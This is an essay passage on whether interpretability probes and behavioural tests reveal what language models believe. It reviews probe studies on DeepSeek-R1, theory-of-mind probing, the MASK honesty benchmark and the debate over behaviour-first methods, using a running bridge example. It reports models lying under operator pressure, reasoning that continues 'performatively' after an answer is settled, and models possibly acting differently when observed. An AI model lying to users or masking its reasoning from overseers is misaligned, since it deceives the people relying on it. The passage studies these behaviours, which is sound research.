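On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from early on, long before a choice appeared in the written reasoning. In one case, the probe was over 90% confident in option B as soon as DeepSeek-R1 had read a question about the term "New World Order", but the model then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. On GPQA-Diamond, all three methods started low and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues conclude that on easy questions a model's reasoning can be "performative", continuing after the model has privately settled on an answer.

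Some researchers train a probe to predict a model's own answers and call what the probe reads the model's belief. This avoids one problem with truth probes, because the probe can correctly predict the model's answer even when that answer is false. But a probe trained on outputs will find whatever predicts them, including a plan to write "B", which is different from a belief that B is correct.

Some results suggest that the probe detects more than a plan. On a question about Python, its preferred answer changed around the time the model identified a difference between two versions of the language. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. The model reconsidered or changed course 0.020 times per step in these responses, compared with 0.045 in the others. The probe's reading therefore seems to track how settled the model is, although the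 researchers found no reliable link between when the reading shifted and when the model changed course.

A planned answer would behave similarly, since a plan can also be more or less settled. An answer can also be predictable before anyone has reached it. A clerk who has watched a judge for years may predict her verdict on the first morning of a trial, before the judge has made up her mind. The forced answers are better evidence that DeepSeek-R1 had already settled on B, because they come from the model itself. A dispositionalist would count this readiness to answer "B" toward the belief. However, the letter B means nothing outside the question, so a functionalist would want evidence that the model could also use the information elsewhere, such as in a paragraph on the same topic.

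The prompts asked for the correct choice, so the models usually planned to give the answer they took to be true. To separate the two, a researcher could tell the Mill Road assistant that it is playing a quiz in which every answer must be false. If the probe's reading for "closed" falls as the assistant prepares to say "open", the probe was tracking the planned answer. If the reading stays high, it is a better candidate for the assistant's belief.

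Sometimes no probe of a given kind can separate belief from prediction. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) examines models reading sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. The paper uses "belief state" as a technical term for the probabilities of the hidden states, given the symbols so far. It tests whether the models' activations contain more information about these probabilities than next-symbol predictions do. For one process, the hidden-state probabilities and the next-symbol predictions are linear functions of each other, so no linear probe can tell them apart.

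To see how this can happen, suppose that the next word in a traffic feed is "detour" with probability 0.8 if the bridge is closed and 0.2 if it is open. If c is the assistant's credence that the bridge is closed, then

P("detour") = 0.8c + 0.2(1 − c) = 0.2 + 0.6c

A linear probe that can read P("detour") can therefore also read c. The researcher needs cases where the two vary independently, such as a feed whose next word is always the date, whatever the state of the bridge.

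### Work done by the probe

Boppana and colleagues first tried simple linear probes that each read the activation at a single token. On MMLU-Redux, the best one predicted DeepSeek-R1's final answer 31.85% of the time, compared with about 28% for guessing. A probe that combines activations from all the tokens so far predicted it 87.98% of the time. But a more powerful probe is also more able to compute the answer on its own.

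To check for this, they trained the same kind of probe on random labels, and its accuracy fell to 28.24%. This control is weaker than it looks because random labels have no connection with the questions. Even a probe that could answer every question itself would learn nothing from such labels about new questions.

The differences between layers are more convincing. Probes could predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from about layer 20 onward, but much less well from earlier layers. The early layers also carry the words of the question, so a probe that worked out the answers from those words should have succeeded there too. This argument is weaker for GPT-OSS, where probes also had some success in the first few layers. The forced answers are useful evidence for both models because they don't involve a probe.

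### A record of somebody else's belief

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, used short stories to separate what is true from what a character believes. In one, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. In one version Noor sees this happen, and in the other she does not:

| Does Noor see the swap? | Statement | True in the story? | Does Noor believe it? |
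|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | No |
| No | The pitcher contains almond milk | Yes | No |
| No | The pitcher contains oat milk | No | Yes |

If researchers train a probe only on stories in which the character sees the change, they cannot tell whether it detects what is true or what the character believes. They also need stories in which the character does not see the change.

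Zhu and colleagues trained probes on the attention heads of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small model. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens. Many heads carried accurate information about what was true in the story. Most heads carried none about the character's belief, but probes on some heads in the middle layers identified that belief more than 80% of the time.

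So while a model reads about Noor, its activations can encode both the fact that the pitcher holds almond milk and Noor's belief that it holds oat milk. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) reports a similar result for a model that takes video as well as text. If a model believed everything it encoded, it would hold contradictory beliefs whenever it read about someone who was wrong.

Zhu and colleagues treat the other reading, of what is true in the story, as the model's own belief. This goes too far, because the pitcher is fictional and the labels only record what the narrator says. To find the model's own view, researchers would need a narrator who could be wrong. For example, a character in a blog post could think the Mill Road bridge is open, while the blogger says it is closed and live traffic data show that it is open.

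Mistral also used its record of the character's belief. When the researchers pushed its activations toward "the character believes this, but it is false", its accuracy on questions about mistaken characters rose from 33% to 66%, while random edits left it at 33%. Accuracy on characters who were not mistaken fell from 95% to 85%. The same kind of edit raised DeepSeek-7B's accuracy on mistaken characters from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories where it got both versions right hardly changed (37% to 38%). The edit may therefore have mostly made DeepSeek-7B more likely to call characters mistaken.

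These edits show that a state can influence a model's output without being the model's own belief. The distinction depends on which outputs the state influences. The model should rely on the pitcher's actual contents when a customer with an almond allergy asks whether the cappuccino is safe, but on what Noor thinks is in it when someone asks what Noor will tell the customer.

Tests that simply ask questions can make the opposite mistake. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* (2026) tested whether nine models could keep track of beliefs that users stated. When the belief was false, the models tended to check the claim instead of reporting what the user believed. Telling them not to fact-check raised accuracy on false claims from 51% to 88%. An assistant asked about the traveler's belief may therefore give its own view instead.

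### The MASK benchmark

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, test whether models lie, so they first need to establish what each model believes. They define a belief as the answer a model gives when it is under no pressure to deceive, provided that the answer is consistent with its answers to related questions. Applied to the bridge, the procedure would be:

1. A bus company instructs the assistant to reassure customers that its services are running normally, and a customer asks whether the Mill Road bridge is open. This is the pressure prompt.
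2. In neutral prompts, the researchers ask three times whether the bridge is open. For yes-or-no claims like this one, they also ask two indirect questions.
3. Another language model works out which answer each reply gives, if any.
4. If the neutral answers agree with each other and the answer under pressure contradicts them, the assistant has lied.

If the neutral answers disagree or the model doesn't know, Ren and colleagues record that it has no belief and do not count its statement as a lie. They record evasive replies separately. The benchmark has about 1,500 examples. Ten well-known models of the time lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of the examples. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but not more honest, so the benchmark does not just measure knowledge.

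Ren and colleagues' main honesty score is the share of examples on which the model did not lie, so a model with fewer consistent beliefs can score higher. For example, a model that has consistent beliefs on 90 of 100 examples and lies on 27 scores 73%, while a model that has them on only 40 and lies on 20 scores 80%. Yet the second model lied on half of the examples where it had a consistent belief, and the first on only 30%. In one analysis, Ren and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving out the examples without a consistent belief.

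The method assumes that neutral questions bring out what a model believes. Asking three times can rule out guessing, but a model that has memorized a sentence will also repeat it. The indirect questions are a better check. Ren and colleagues found that larger models gave consistent answers more often, and they take this as support for studying beliefs in models. But larger models may simply be better at memorizing.

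A second assumption is that the pressure prompt changes what the model says but not what it believes. The researchers therefore left out prompts that claimed to contain new evidence. In some examples, the operator's instructions supply the facts. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) notes that these examples include no questions about belief. The researchers instead assume that the model believes what its instructions say.

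Ren and colleagues also built the intent to mislead into the scenarios and did not test for it separately. They avoided obvious fiction, but a model told to speak for a company could still be playing a part. As a check, they asked GPT-4o afterward, outside its role, whether it had lied, and its answers agreed with the benchmark 83.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of intent, because the model could have compared its earlier statement with a new answer, as it could with a statement written by someone else.

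The benchmark would be a stronger test of belief if it also required models to act under pressure. If the assistant tells customers that the bridge is open but sends the company's own vans another way, the detour is evidence that it believes the bridge is closed, as its neutral answers said. If it sends the vans across, it may have no settled belief about the closure, even though its neutral answers agreed.

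### All four standards together

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, apply all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, using linear probes with controls on both whole layers and single attention heads. They report that large models are strongly sensitive to truth and that pushing activations along the probe's direction reliably changes what these models do. Probes trained on varied data find truth directions that hold across subjects, but coherence is only moderate. The results are most encouraging for single heads, and Mendozza and Søgaard say the results fit some standard philosophical accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, a less demanding version of functionalism.

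Testing the standards together is an improvement, because a state that merely coincides with truth on one dataset will often fail to influence behavior or to work on other subjects. But if editing the state changes only a model's true-or-false answers and not its plans, the state might be a planned answer. Even a state that affects plans might be acceptance rather than belief, since acceptance can also meet all four standards.

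### Whether behavior should come first

Friedman and Duede argue that probes are too fragile to reveal what a model believes, as the failures on negated statements suggest, and too coarse to separate belief from similar states. They think researchers should start with a model's behavior in varied settings, and they use an example from neuroscience to compare this to the study of flight. People first saw birds flying by flapping their wings and could then ask what feathers contribute, but nobody could discover flight by examining an ostrich feather.

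They treat language models as conversational agents and suggest varying the training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the available tools, and the contents of the context window. One of their examples is a study by Geng and colleagues. It asked models moral and political questions, such as whether to ban single-use plastics, and had them choose an action, such as picking disposable or reusable utensils. After the models debated the issue or read about it, both their stated views and their choices shifted.

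Friedman and Duede point out that this result can be stated without saying that the models believe anything. That is convenient for a company that only wants to know whether long conversations change its assistant's behavior, but the study doesn't test whether the assistant has beliefs.

The best reply to their critique is that behavioral tests are open to the same rival explanations and offer fewer ways to exclude them. To create a new setting, a researcher has to change the text the model reads, which may also change what it believes, whereas editing an activation leaves the text the same. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that a model may behave differently when it detects that someone is observing it. If so, more behavioral tests may not help, because the model may detect those too.

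The coarseness of probes also depends partly on the data. The stories about Noor show that researchers can separate two states that usually coincide by writing cases in which they differ. Friedman and Duede are right that nobody yet has a suitable dataset for acceptance, which is a reason to build one. They also seem right that researchers need to know how belief and acceptance differ in behavior before they can write cases to train a probe.

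### The standards on each account

The four standards do not have the same status. Some describe part of what it is to have a belief, some are only evidence that a researcher has found one, and some just make the researcher's work easier. Which is which depends on the account of belief:

| Standard | Dispositionalism | Functionalism | Interpretationism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Evidence | Evidence | Part of belief for Davidson, evidence for Lewis |
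| Coherence | Part of belief, in behavior | Part of belief | Part of belief, in behavior |
| Uniformity | Convenience | Convenience | Convenience |
| Use | Part of belief, in behavior | Part of belief | Part of belief, in behavior |

Davidson's principle of charity makes accuracy part of belief, whereas Lewis's version allows for reasonable mistakes. On the other two accounts, accuracy only helps a researcher find the right state.

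All three accounts require some coherence. A belief's stereotype and its functional role both include drawing conclusions from it, and Herrmann and Levinstein note that Davidson and Lewis treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs. The requirement applies to the model's behavior, meaning what it says, concludes and does. If a probe's readings are incoherent but the model's behavior is not, a dispositionalist or interpretationist can attribute the incoherence to the probe.

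The use standard shows a similar difference, because only functionalists require an internal state that produces the action. None of the accounts requires uniformity.

### One set of results for the bridge

Suppose the assistant has read a recent closure notice, and a researcher obtains the following invented results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Probe on settled facts about places, plain and negated | 94% right |
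| Probe on settled facts about chemistry | 58% right |
| Same kind of probe on the first layer, facts about places | 52% right |
| Readings for "closed" and "open" | 0.90 and 0.15 |
| Reading for "closed" when the assistant must answer falsely | 0.88 |
| Reading for "closed" when the traveler wrongly thinks the bridge is open | 0.89 |
| Reading for "closed" when a missed flight is at stake | 0.91 |
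| Assistant's normal behavior | Says "closed" in 96% of answers, avoids the bridge in 90% of routes |
| Behavior after an edit toward "open" | Says "closed" in 12% of answers, avoids the bridge in 88% of routes |

The reading for "closed" stays about the same when the assistant must give a false answer, when the traveler disagrees and when the stakes rise, so it is probably not a planned answer, a record of the traveler's belief or a precaution. The poor result on the first layer suggests that the probe is not computing the truth from the words alone. The readings for "closed" and "open" add up to 1.05, close to the 1 that coherence requires. The result for chemistry means that the researcher needs another probe for that subject, but it does not count against a belief about the bridge on any of the three accounts.

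The accounts diverge once the assistant is edited. A dispositionalist can say that the unedited assistant comes close to believing the bridge is closed, at least if belief doesn't require conscious experience, because it usually says so and usually avoids the bridge. After the edit, it is an in-between case, since it says the bridge is open but still plans around it.

An interpretationist would also attribute the belief to the unedited assistant. The edited assistant is harder to interpret. It may still believe the bridge is closed but want travelers to think otherwise, though it would then be odd to give them routes that avoid the bridge. If no combination of beliefs and desires predicts both its answers and its routes, the interpretationist may have to say it no longer has a definite belief about the bridge.

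For a functionalist, the edited state cannot be the whole belief, because it controls the answers but hardly affects the routes. Another state must be causing the detours, perhaps one that stores the closure separately for planning. The researcher should look for a state that changes the answers, the routes and the advice about the number 9 bus together. If the researcher had tested the edit only on the assistant's answers, they would have seen "closed" become "open" and might have concluded they had found the belief.
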